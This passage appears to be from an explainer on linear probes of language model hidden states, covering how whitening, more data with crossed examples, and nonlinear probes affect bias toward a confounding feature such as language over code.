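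Whitening removes this bias towards high-variance directions by dividing each principal component by its standard deviation before fitting the probe. Standardising the original dimensions is not enough, because they remain correlated. If 400 standardised dimensions vary together with language, their shared direction has a variance of 400, which whitening reduces to 1.

Holstege and colleagues tested this on artificial data where the confounder matched the label in 90% of 1,000 training examples and had five times the scale of the concept. Whitening gave nearly perfect accuracy, even in the worst cell, when there were fewer noise dimensions than examples, and it still helped a great deal when there were more. When I put the experiment's values into their formulas for the second case, the concept contributes about 0.97 to the score and the confounder only 0.02.

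But as the match approaches 100%, both contributions approach 0.5. English code would then be on the decision boundary, so whitening can weaken the probe's preference for language but can't make the probe prefer code. The formulas also assume normally distributed features with equal noise, so they are only a rough guide to language model hidden states. With more dimensions than examples, whitening can greatly inflate uninformative directions. Holstege and colleagues limit this by using an adjusted estimate of the variances.

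More data from the same source helps if it includes crossed examples. In the same proportions, 10,000 passages would include 1,000 crossed ones, which are harder for the probe to memorise by their quirks than 100. But if code is sometimes difficult to recognise, language still improves predictions for that source, so the probe would give language some weight even with unlimited data. If the source contains no crossed examples, more of the same data can't help the probe distinguish the two features.

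A larger, nonlinear probe can find concepts that a linear one misses, but the confounder still fits the training labels just as well. The larger probe can also more easily memorise the training examples that the confounder doesn't fit. For instance, Wang, Wei and colleagues found that a small neural network wrongly flagged cleaned prompts as harmful, much as their linear probes did.
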